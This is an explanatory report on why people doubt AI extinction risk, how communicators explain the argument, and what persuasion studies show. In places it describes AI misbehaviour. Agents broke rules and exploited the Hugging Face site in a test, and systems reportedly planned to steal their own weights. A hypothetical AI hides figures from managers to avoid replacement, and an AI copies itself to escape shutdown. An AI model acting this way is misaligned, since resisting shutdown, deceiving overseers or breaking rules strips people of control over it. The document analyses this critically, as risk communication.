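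One reply to Ng's main point is that the argument does describe how extinction could happen, through a system with the wrong goal that people cannot stop. Ng does not discuss this reasoning in his letter, so readers cannot tell which step he rejects. Still, people who claim that something unprecedented may happen should offer more than a possible mechanism, and in June 2023 they had little else. The laboratory tests and the Hugging Face incident have since provided some evidence that AI systems break rules to reach a goal. The last step, from breaking rules to overpowering humanity, remains speculative.

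The history of panics is a good reason to ask for evidence before believing a warning, but a weaker reason to expect the warning about AI to be false. Lists of past panics include only false alarms, and leave out early warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. The car, which some people called "the devil wagon", did not destroy the world, but it does kill more than a million people a year. A warning of human extinction that proved right could not appear on any list, because no one would survive to record it.

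Ng ended by promising to keep an open mind and to talk to people who might explain the risk to him, rather than laughing at the claim.

### What AI researchers worry about

Ng also cited Chris Manning, another computer scientist, who believed that a large, quiet majority of the field did not share the fears of its loudest members. A survey by University College London gives this some support. The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries one open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by topic. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4 percent named existential risk.

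| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development of superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient systems, and loss of human agency are all closely related to existential risk, and people who worry about controlling advanced AI may well have extinction in mind. Together with the 3.4 percent for existential risk, these topics account for at most about 10 percent, since an answer could count under more than one topic. Karanam did most of the sorting by hand and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and companies.

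Karanam calls the result a corrective to media hype, and it does correct the impression that most researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But respondents named their biggest worry rather than estimating probabilities. Someone who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction has a 5 percent chance could sensibly answer "misinformation". The result is therefore compatible with the 2016 survey, in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. One respondent did reject the extinction scenario outright, saying they were not worried about rogue machines from films, like HAL 9000 or Skynet, but about what people would do with much more "stupid" AI.

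The German study comes closer to measuring doubt, because participants rated how likely each statement was to come true. The experts thought it very unlikely that AI would destroy humanity within ten years. They also thought loss of control unlikely, while the public thought it more likely than not. The experts were a small group whom Brauner and colleagues reached mainly through academic contacts and publication lists, and 11 of them claimed only basic knowledge of AI. Ten years is a short time, so an expert who fears that AI will destroy humanity in the 2040s could have given the same answer.

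People with no technical training have good reason to be unsure when they learn that experts disagree, but the disagreement is not evidence that AI is safe. Few people would drive across a bridge if half the engineers who inspected it thought it had a 5 percent chance of collapsing, even if the other half thought it was sound.

### Suspicion of the companies

Some people doubt the warning because of who gives it. AI companies that tell the public their products might end the world also advertise how powerful those products are. Ng quotes an article in The Atlantic that called talk of doom "a decoy", and explains how it could work. While regulators spend their time preventing AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, which no nuclear power has publicly considered allowing, they are not writing rules on privacy, transparency or competition that would cost the companies money. He also cites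 the linguist Emily Bender, who regards the warnings as a distraction from harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

The suspicion is reasonable, and most Americans distrust the heads of AI companies. But a motive for making a claim does not make the claim false, and a company that wants customers and light regulation also has reason to call its products safe. Ng earns money from teaching people to use AI, so he too benefits when people are enthusiastic about it, but that is not a reason to reject his objection.

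The suspicion also explains only some of the warnings. Turing and Wiener raised the possibility before there was an AI industry, and Hinton and Coxon had left their jobs in the industry. Coxon's critics suspect him of helping campaigners for stricter regulation, which is nearly the opposite of the decoy theory. Someone who distrusts every company can still examine the argument as Ord or Carlsmith presents it.

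### Do these explanations fit the polls of late 2026?

All these explanations try to account for indifference or disbelief, but by the autumn of 2026 Americans did not sound indifferent. Up to three in four said they were concerned when a pollster raised the risk, and in the AP-NORC poll about eight in ten said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority, the Los Angeles Times reports.

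Avoidance of death is the explanation that fits the evidence least well. If most people could not engage with the idea of extinction, so many would hardly have told pollsters that it worried them, and the Wikipedia article about it would not have drawn so many readers. People may still admit the worry and then avoid thinking about it, since answering a poll takes only a few seconds. The tendency to underestimate growth is also harder to see in these figures. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, though people can find a change too fast and still underestimate where it will lead.

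Availability fits the new figures better, since the hacking incident and Coxon's resignation gave people recent events to think of. The affect heuristic also fits them better, because it predicts that people who came to dislike the industry over its data centres would also come to see AI as more dangerous. But when an explanation fits both calm and alarm, its fit with the figures is weak evidence for it. A stronger test would measure how people feel about AI first, then check whether those feelings predict how they react to the argument.

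The reasoned doubts also still apply, because people can be concerned about AI without believing it will cause extinction. Only about a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction, and many of the others may agree with Ng that nobody has shown how it would happen, or may think the chance is small. The psychological explanations now mostly need to explain why people who worry about AI don't treat it as a priority. Few voters put AI among their top issues, and many of the others may have a reason close to the one Theusch gave, which is that they can picture losing their jobs but can't think of anything they could do about the other risks.

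## How is the argument explained to non-specialists?

Anyone who explains the argument to the public has to lead listeners from AI they know, such as a chatbot or a car that keeps its lane, to a system nobody has built. Communicators do this in several ways, most of which make one step of the argument clear and leave out others, so listeners can easily remember the claim without the reasoning.

### Starting from a familiar system

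In the chapter that an admirer shared as *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, Ord first sketches the early history of AI research. He then describes networks that recognise cats, systems that translate and drive, and a 2015 algorithm that learned dozens of Atari games from just the score and the pixels on the screen. After these examples, he asks what would happen if an AI system surpassed people in almost every domain. *Talking to friends and the public*, a practical guide from the campaign group ControlAI, similarly recommends starting with what AI can do today, moving on to worries people already have, and finishing with the longer-term risk.

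This approach makes clear that the danger would come from abilities that developers add to useful systems, and that it doesn't require an evil machine. But it can wrongly suggest that improving self-driving cars automatically leads to general AI. A listener may also conclude that today's self-driving taxis are dangerous. A careful explainer therefore says that the danger begins roughly when a system makes long-range plans and can work out that people might stop it.

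Some familiar examples direct listeners to the wrong danger. ControlAI suggests using facial recognition, which began as a convenience and became a tool of mass surveillance. The example is easy to follow, but it involves people misusing a system that works as they intend, so it prepares listeners to worry about governments rather than loss of control. Other listeners stay focused on the familiar harms. One reader of the newsletter Slow Boring, commenting on an article about AI catastrophe, argued that money would be better spent on addressing deaths from AI drivers, because autonomous cars would kill people on a large scale sooner than killer robots.

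### Analogies

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* describes an argument by analogy as reasoning that if something is true of B, and A is like B, then it is also true of A. For example, governments regulate cigarettes, which may do more harm than good. AI may also do more harm than good, so governments should regulate it too. The conclusion follows only if A resembles B in the respect that matters, and most disputes about AI analogies are about whether it does.

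The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on people. Ord makes the same point with chimpanzees and blackbirds. The comparison explains how intelligence can bring power over a stronger animal, and why harm doesn't require hatred. But gorillas did not design humans, train them or test them first. People also compete with gorillas for land, and the argument needs to establish that an AI system's aims would compete with ours. A reader of The Argument complained that such comparisons are "extremely specific in ways that don't generalize". For example, many dogs live comfortably even though they are also less intelligent than people.

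Russell also uses King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The myth shows why it is dangerous to have a powerful servant who does exactly what you say. But it misleads people about how AI gets its goals, because it suggests that developers state a wish and the system carries it out, when training may produce a goal that nobody asked for. Bostrom's similar thought experiment describes an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. One Slow Boring reader called it "the real revelation" about AI safety. But a commenter on Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016) found it hard to believe that anything could be intelligent and yet fixated on paperclips and unmoved by rational appeals.

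Comparisons with nuclear technology help explain that governments can control dangerous technology and that safety has to come early. ControlAI suggests telling people that early nuclear scientists did not wait until reactors were running to think about containment, cooling and fail-safes. This overstates the scientists' caution, since the first reactor, which they built under a Chicago sports stand in 1942, had emergency control rods but no radiation shielding or cooling system. The analogy is also limited because a reactor has no goals and nobody can copy one in seconds. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opposing opinions on AI risk, includes the view that AI is frightening, especially in military uses, but that the nuclear analogy is invalid. Some critics quoted by Making Science Public (2024), a blog on the language of science, object to the policy the analogy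 suggests. They say that rules modelled on nuclear weapons would protect technology companies from competition without preventing anyone from building powerful AI.

A pandemic is a better comparison for something that copies itself and spreads faster than people respond. However, *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* points out that countries have mandatory disease reporting, well-known bodies that receive the reports, and safety standards for laboratories. The arrangements for AI are much weaker, so the comparison may make AI sound better supervised than it is. Because a virus doesn't plan, the comparison also fails to convey that an AI might.

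Reassuring analogies also have faults. Some critics call a language model a "stochastic parrot" to say that it strings words together by probability, without reference to what they mean. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) accepts that this describes what developers train the model to do, but argues that it does not cover everything the trained model can do.

Even ordinary verbs can work as metaphors. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns that phrases such as "AI thinks" mislead the public and even scientists. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing only the description of a model changed what kind of mind people thought it had. The 2026 overview does not recommend banning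 such words, which are useful shorthand if the speaker makes clear that they describe what a system does and not what it feels.

Someone explaining the risk can make analogies less misleading by using two with different faults and saying where each one fails. The gorilla and Midas analogies work reasonably well together, since the first is about power and the second about goals.

### Stories and blunt claims

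*AI 2027* presents the argument as a story with dates, in which a fictional American company automates its own research until humans can no longer control its AI systems. The story shows how the steps could connect, for instance by having competition with China give managers a reason to continue after a warning sign. But each added detail makes the story easier to picture and less likely to come true exactly as told, and readers may think the whole argument no longer applies once 2027 has passed.

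A story also has to assume things that sceptics dispute. Its creators defend their assumptions elsewhere. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, for example, AI Futures Project answers critics who think that advanced AI would spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people could control AI without aligning it. Someone who has only watched the film may not know about these disagreements.

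The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes clear that they are warning about human extinction, not a lesser harm such as unemployment. But people who know only the title may think "it" means the chatbot on their phone, when it means superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. The title also makes extinction sound nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this, but Carlsmith, who takes the same danger seriously, gave a far lower estimate.

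MIRI, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, does not expect the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to be a full explanation. Its 2024 communications strategy distinguished "wave" content, such as talk shows and social media posts, from "rock" content, such as books and its website. The plan is for people to hear the claim in wave content and look up the reasons in rock content, which depends on their being curious enough to look further. The book's online supplement answers common questions chapter by chapter. *The Problem*, a shorter introduction from MIRI, opens more gently with the AI companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a person can. One reader of The Argument who had followed Yudkowsky for almost twenty years preferred to send friends the magazine's review of the book, expecting them to find Yudkowsky himself off-putting.

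### Expert warnings, percentages and demonstrations

Quoting an expert takes a few seconds, and non-specialists are right to give some weight to expert opinion. ControlAI supplies quotations for this purpose, including one in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes the bad case as "lights out for all of us". But people can't learn from a warning alone how the danger would arise. *De ce se tem experții AI de dispariția omenirii*, an explainer in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul on why AI experts fear the end of humanity, quotes Coxon and cites Hinton and Bengio, but notes that Coxon did not explain exactly how AI could kill everyone.

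Experts also change their minds. ControlAI quotes Bengio as a scientific authority on the danger, but in 2019 he said that superintelligent AI was very far off and perhaps impossible, according to BBC News' *Why Terminator*. Anyone who quotes him should mention that he changed his view, because the change is more informative than his name alone. Ord relies less on expert authority. He names Russell and DeepMind's Shane Legg only to rebut the claim that people who work in AI are not worried, which takes only a few names.

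Stating the risk as a percentage shows how worried a speaker is, because someone might say "AI could kill us all" whether they put the chance at 1 percent or 90. But Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* objects that a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. Michael Vermeer, a security specialist at the research organisation RAND, calls such forecasts "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions nobody can test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He and his colleagues studied whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or manipulation of the climate. They could not rule it out, but concluded that anyone attempting it would face significant constraints.

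These criticisms are fair when a speaker presents the number as a measurement. They apply equally to somebody confident that the chance is close to zero. Different people's numbers also often refer to different events. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent was for AI killing all humans within a decade. Amodei's figure of 10 to 25 percent, which ControlAI also quotes, was for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilisation". That need not mean extinction, and the quotation gives no deadline.

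Demonstrations of AI systems misbehaving give people something to examine for themselves. Big Technology describes the Hugging Face hack as a glimpse of the danger, because hundreds of AI agents worked together to exploit the site's weaknesses to reach a goal in a test. But breaking rules in a test is not the same as seeking power, and reports that agents have "gone rogue" can make people think the agents developed minds of their own. The Los Angeles Times commentary blames the people in charge, who encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. Poor supervision may have given the agents the opportunity, but a listener will still want to know why they exploited the site.

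### The dispute over *Terminator*

People who want the public to take the risk seriously disagree about its most famous comparison, to *Terminator*. In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast that AI risk does not look much like the film, and that films about robots who loathe humanity had damaged work on the problem by making it sound ridiculous. Yudkowsky has complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. The blogger skluug (2022) cites both remarks in a reply, *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*.

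According to skluug, the films and the argument share the ideas that people may create AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Critics also misremember the plot. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet attacks to protect itself after its operators panic and try to shut it down, not out of hatred. skluug adds that a speaker who denies the resemblance and then describes machines exterminating humanity will seem confused or evasive.

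The journalist Yglesias (2022) defends comparing AI risk to the Terminator films in *The case for Terminator analogies*, an article in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He imagines someone mentioning the film to an AI safety researcher at a party. The researcher says that the risk is basically like that, but without androids with shotguns, and that the worrying part is Skynet deciding that humanity itself is the threat. Yglesias points out that most people will never read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He also argues that because researchers who dismiss the danger dislike the films, those who fear it should embrace them. That does not follow, since the films could annoy those researchers and still mislead everyone else.

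The comparison to Terminator misleads people about what would keep them safe. In the films, the military connects Skynet to its weapons, so the obvious remedy is to keep AI away from missiles. A Slow Boring reader concluded this, and wanted a manual override for other things. Both are sensible precautions, but neither would stop a system that gains access by hacking or persuasion. The films also show people fighting robots on fairly equal terms. skluug accepts that the films mostly leave out superintelligence, and says the real risk would therefore be "worse than Terminator".

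Sceptics use the same image to dismiss the warnings. R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026) appeared ten days after Coxon resigned. A US congressman said that AI's possible harms do not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". In *Domination*, Butterick calls the assumption that an AI would build humanoid soldiers the "Skynet fallacy", because it would have no reason to do so when it could use simpler and cheaper methods. Showing that a robot army is absurd therefore does not address the argument for AI risk.

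Both sides rely mainly on their impressions of what listeners think. Yglesias's reply seems better when a listener brings up the film, because it accepts what the person already knows and corrects the misleading part. A speaker has less reason to bring up the film first.

### "Why not just switch it off?"

MIRI's *Can we just pull the plug?* starts with the practical obstacles to shutting an AI down. The most powerful AI systems run in data centres, so switching off a phone does nothing to them, and companies are reluctant to turn off something that earns money. MIRI adds that companies have seen AI systems planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) and found reasons to dismiss each incident. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* gives the example of a rocket in a hurricane's path, whose managers kept persuading themselves that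 the forecast was acceptable until it was too late to move the rocket.

These answers give good reasons to think that people might act too late, but they do not show that people would be unable to act, which is what many listeners want to know. Communicators address that question by arguing that an AI could copy itself. Ord imagines a system that hides copies of itself across the internet, and asks who could get every hard drive erased. The Spectator gave its readers a similar answer in its review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. MIRI's point about data centres raises a problem for this argument, since a copy hidden on a home computer might survive there without being able to run. Ord's system avoids the problem by taking over millions of machines, which is possible but adds another speculative step.

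When non-specialists ask whether we could just unplug an AI, a fair short answer is that people can switch off today's systems, but they might hesitate too long, and a far more capable system might be able to prevent them. *Can't we just unplug it?* reports that policymakers were "very receptive" to an answer about what makes systems hard to shut down, and contrasts this answer with the more technical theory of off switches.

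### "Why would a machine want anything?"

Russell uses the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to explain why a machine might avoid being switched off. Conitzer, a computer scientist, quotes it in a paper on AI and shutdown. The explanation works well because it doesn't assume the machine has feelings, but it makes self-preservation sound inevitable, which it may not be. Conitzer discusses giving an AI the main goal of being turned off. Thorstad's objection also applies, since a system that valued other things as well might let someone stop it.

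Many people then object that a very intelligent AI would understand what its makers meant. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten replies that evolution shaped people to have as many descendants as possible, and people know this, yet few men donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. By the same reasoning, an AI could understand what its makers wanted without wanting it too. The analogy answers the objection directly, but developers can notice an error and retrain an AI, which has no equivalent in evolution.

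Others assume that somebody would have to program a machine to seek power, which *AI Risk Skepticism* lists among the common technical objections. A useful short reply is that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, discusses this contrast. The reply corrects the idea that someone types in every goal, though it understates how much developers control, including the data, rewards and tests.

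### "Isn't this company hype?"

Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) argues that warnings from the heads of AI companies are so full of marketing language that readers can't tell how serious the threat is. ControlAI advises telling sceptics that the chief executives themselves are raising concerns. But someone who asks about hype already distrusts those executives, so this answer relies on people they don't believe.

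Big Technology gives a better reply, which is that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing because they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, which could slow the companies down just as they prepare to sell shares. It also concedes that speaking out can be good for a whistleblower's career. According to the Los Angeles Times, a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus for investors warned that the company's work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Companies use prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is hardly an advertisement, but it may reflect lawyers' caution more than conviction. All these replies are about motives, so someone explaining the risk still has to give the argument for it.

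A related objection is that the real danger is people. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of humans using AI to oppress and kill other humans. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* discusses a version called the Argument from Human Frailty, which holds that society could prevent the same disasters by guarding against reckless or malicious people. People who explain AI risk can agree with much of this, because their own account includes careless developers. The disagreement is over whether better human conduct would be enough if nobody knew how to make a very capable system accept correction.

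### Advice from tests and advice from experience

The ControlAI guide tells readers to listen first, avoid jargon, admit uncertainty and end with concrete next steps. It cites no tests of this advice. The advice on *Terminator* and unplugging an AI also comes from experience. A speaker who remembers a receptive audience cannot know how it would have reacted to a different answer.

Research on other subjects supports some of the guide's advice. *Science Communications for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hudson and Franklin, 2023) reviews evidence against the "information-deficit model", the idea that people distrust a technology because they lack facts. In studies of carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food, facts affected opinion less than people's values did, and people who had already formed an opinion used new facts to confirm it. That is a good reason to find out what listeners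 think before explaining anything. The paper also cites an experiment in which users found a short written list of the factors behind an AI's decision easier to understand than a numerical explanation, although the numbers contained more information. None of this research was about extinction. The Slate Star Codex experiment, which compared introductory essays on AI risk, is one of the few direct tests.

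### A paragraph rewritten for a taxi passenger

One paragraph in Ord's chapter explains why an AI might resist being switched off. It is clear to a reader who has followed the pages before it, but it depends on technical terms such as "reward" and "instrumental goal". For someone who has ridden in a driverless taxi, it could go like this:

> If a company switched off a driverless taxi halfway through your trip, you would be late, but the car would not try to stop the company. Its software deals with lanes and pedestrians, not with the company's decisions. Now suppose the company puts a far more capable AI in charge of the whole business and asks it to keep waiting times as short as possible. This AI can write software, hire people and plan years ahead. If the managers decide to replace it, the AI can work out that passengers may wait longer once it is gone. That gives it a reason to stop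 the managers, perhaps by hiding the figures that worry them. It does not need to be afraid or angry. It has to stay switched on to keep waiting times short, just as it has to keep the cars charged. Its makers could try to build it to accept being replaced, but nobody yet knows how to be sure that it would. Researchers disagree about how likely such an AI would be to resist.

| Ord's wording | Change | Reason |
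|---|---|---|
| AI systems "steering us down a bad path" | Begins with a taxi ride | The passenger can compare the explanation with something that happened to them |
| "a sufficiently intelligent system" | Lists what the AI can do | Shows which abilities matter, and that the taxi lacks them |
| "maximize its reward" | Keep waiting times short | "Reward" sounds like a treat, but in training it is a score |
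| "a form of incapacitation" | Passengers may wait longer | Connects the shutdown to the AI's task |
| Not "fear, resentment, or the urge to survive" | Not afraid or angry | Keeps Ord's point in fewer words, because films suggest the opposite |
| "an instrumental goal of survival" | Like charging the cars | Replaces a technical term with an everyday means to an end |
| Resistance "follows directly" | The AI "has a reason", and researchers disagree | Thorstad and others dispute that having a reason leads to acting on it |

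The rewrite is longer than the original and leaves out two points. The managers choose the goal and say it aloud, as Midas did, so a passenger would not learn that training can produce a goal nobody chose. The rewrite also doesn't address whether the AI would succeed. Adding both points would turn one paragraph into three, and a listener at a bus stop might leave before hearing them all.

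## Which explanations change people's minds?

A few researchers have tested explanations of the risk by giving people something to read, watch or hear and checking whether their answers changed. People usually become more worried, at least for a few minutes. There is much less evidence that one explanation works better than another.

Some tests provide stronger evidence than others. In the simplest design, researchers ask a question, show people a text and ask again. If the answers change, the text may be the reason, but people may also answer differently because they have seen the question before or want to please the researchers. In a stronger design, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts or to join a control group, which reads something unrelated or nothing. If readers of the text are more worried than the control group afterward, the repeated question can't be the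 reason. To find out whether the worry lasts, researchers have to ask again weeks later.

### Do people become more worried?

*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Alexander, 2016) reports one of the oldest tests, which is also among the best designed. In September 2016 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, was trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk and wondered whether someone else's was already better. He asked his blog's readers to each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, including a draft of his own. The fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10 percent of readers were fairly sure who had written the essay they read.

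Alexander's main question, chosen in advance, was how concerned people were about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Average concern rose by 0.5 points, and people who had read about AI ended up significantly more concerned than the placebo group. Only half the participants answered the question beforehand, because Alexander worried that people would remember their first answer and raise it to please him. Answering beforehand made no noticeable difference.

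One commenter suggested that some readers may have moved towards an essay's view out of politeness, since they could tell it was trying to convince them, and especially as many of them admired Alexander. He replied that people in the placebo group kept asking what their essay had to do with AI, so they had evidently not recognised it as a placebo. But the design does not settle the doubt, because readers of the other four essays still knew what the author wanted them to believe.

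Alexander's audience was also unusually familiar with the debate about AI risk. Only about 2 percent had never heard of it, and 60 percent said they knew it fairly well. His result therefore mostly shows how much one more essay changes the views of people who already know about the debate.

Johanna, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if they were misused or got out of control. Participants then rated the risk from 1 to 7, where 7 meant "extremely high". Two percent of the control group chose 7, compared with 9 percent of those who read the most frightening article. If the groups were equal in size, this 7-percentage-point difference has a margin of error of just under 4 points, so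 it is unlikely to be due to chance.

News reports seem to have an effect too, though the evidence is weaker. In December 2022 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory showed news articles or videos to 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten groups of 50. According to Georgiadis's *Paper Summary* (2023), their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. About 40 percent either named AI as a possible cause of extinction for the first time or ranked it higher than before. In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more news items on 350 Americans. According to the Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the item.

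Neither study had a control group. The 40 percent figure is also weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks, because participants listed possible causes of extinction just after reading or watching a warning that AI might be one. They could name AI from memory without believing the warning. It is more surprising that about 60 percent did not move AI up their list.

The Observatory's study found larger rises in concern than Alexander did. His readers already knew the subject, so they had less to learn, but the Observatory's study also had no control group, which may have inflated its figures. Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) provides stronger evidence that such texts raise concern, though it mainly studied distraction.

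### How long does the change last?

About a month later, on 20 October 2016, Alexander asked his participants to answer again without reading anything (*AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, Alexander, 2016). About two-thirds of the effect remained, and every group that had read about AI was still significantly more concerned than the placebo group.

But a commenter counted 3,627 participants in the first survey and 2,347 in the second, a loss of about 35 percent, and suggested that some had found the subject too unpleasant to think about again. The dropout can't explain the original rise, which Alexander measured the same day, but it could make the effect look more lasting than it was if people who had stopped worrying were less likely to come back.

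Georgiadis did not measure how long her effect lasted. She cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, which is not far from Alexander's result.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then discussed it with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be better at interpreting human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

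*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses survey answers from the 89 people who responded both before and after the event. Roughly 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered the first survey and 113 answered the second. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, assuming that AI companies could carry on largely unimpeded.

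People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 percent, using the midpoints. That makes the change look bigger than it was, because the median is the answer of the person in the middle and jumps by a whole range when that answer crosses a boundary. The average rose by much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 chose the same range as before.

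| Familiarity with the argument before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

People who had heard only a little about the argument changed their estimates most. Sixty percent of them raised their estimate and none lowered it, while no self-described expert raised theirs and 20 percent lowered it. The groups started with similar estimates, so high starting estimates don't explain why no expert raised theirs. People who knew the argument well had probably already made up their minds. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were also better able to engage with the counterarguments.

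However, 60 percent of the newcomers is only nine people, and 20 percent of the experts is only two. If a quarter of all such experts would raise their estimate after an evening like this, about 6 percent of random groups of ten would still include no one who did. Participants also rated their own familiarity, and only after the event, when the talk could have affected how much they thought they had known.

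The audience gave higher answers after the event than before it, with 29 of the 35 people who changed their answers moving up. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the chance of 29 or more rises would have been less than 1 in 10,000. The event probably caused the change, since little else happened to all these people in that hour. But the argument wasn't the only possible influence. The speaker was confident, people sat among others who had come to hear him, and the survey was part of the programme. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk, which anonymous answers reduce but don't remove. A control group would have shown how much answers change without the talk, but not how much of the rise came from wanting to agree.

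The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023, whose question did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies. Ninety-three percent of the audience agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. These starting figures don't show what the public thinks. The change during the event is more informative, but people who would never attend such a talk may be harder to persuade.

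Because the second survey came immediately, nobody knows whether the change lasted even a day. If it faded as much as the effect in Alexander's trial, the average rise of about 6 points would have shrunk to about 4 after a month.

People also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale and by 0.8 among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really had changed their beliefs. That may be right, but an hour spent on a question that divides experts gives newcomers little reason to feel much surer of the answer. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, which is another reason to repeat the study independently.

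### Are some explanations more persuasive?

The four essays on AI in Alexander's trial differed a good deal in style and length, but not significantly in how much they persuaded people. Lyle Cantor said his essay was about a fifth as long as the others and only slightly less persuasive.

Readers' opinions were a poor guide to which essay would work. Several commenters loved the question-and-answer format of Alexander's own essay and were surprised that it had not done better. One reader gave up on Cantor's essay when it wrongly assumed what she was thinking. It raised the objection that a very intelligent AI would surely realise paperclips were a stupid use of the world's resources, then asked why the reader thought so. Cantor explained that he had expected most readers to have this objection. His approach could help those who do and insult those who don't, which supports the advice to find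 out what listeners think before answering them.

Noah Wilson compared shorter texts in a 2025 pilot study. He recruited 20 friends and relatives and 80 people on Prolific, and each spent about three minutes reading one of four explanations. One described how worried experts are, one explained how a system could pursue a goal too literally and resist being switched off, one used an analogy, and one told a story about people gradually losing control. Seventy-nine percent said the text had made them more concerned.

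The high figure is partly due to the question. Wilson asked people how the text had affected their concern, which invited them to report an effect, instead of measuring their concern before and after. He also had no control group. The story produced the largest average shift, and the text on goals, which came closest to the actual argument, produced the smallest. However, the differences were not statistically significant, and with about 25 readers per text, chance could easily produce that ranking.

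Detecting a small difference between two explanations takes thousands of readers. Suppose 50 percent of the readers of one text say they are worried, compared with 53 percent of the readers of another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a study needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/d² readers for each text, where p is 0.5 and d is the difference, 0.03. This comes to nearly 4,400.

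Judging by research on climate change, a difference of 3 points is realistic to look for. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, 2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six significantly changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. Earlier, five attempts to replicate three highly cited strategies had found only limited evidence that they worked. If advice about AI rests on a single small experiment, later studies could easily find similarly limited support for it.

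### Tone and wording

One of Johanna's three articles dealt only with the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and moved on to hope. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most and led to the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were not significant. The forum's automatic summary of her work nevertheless presents it as a finding that support for the agency was highest after the hopeful article.

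She also asked readers what they had felt. Those who felt more fear gave higher estimates of the risk, but readers found the frightening article less credible, which weakened its effect. Readers who believed regulation would be effective were more likely to support it. These links are weaker evidence than the comparisons between articles, because she did not assign feelings or beliefs at random. Someone who already took the risk seriously may have found the same article more frightening.

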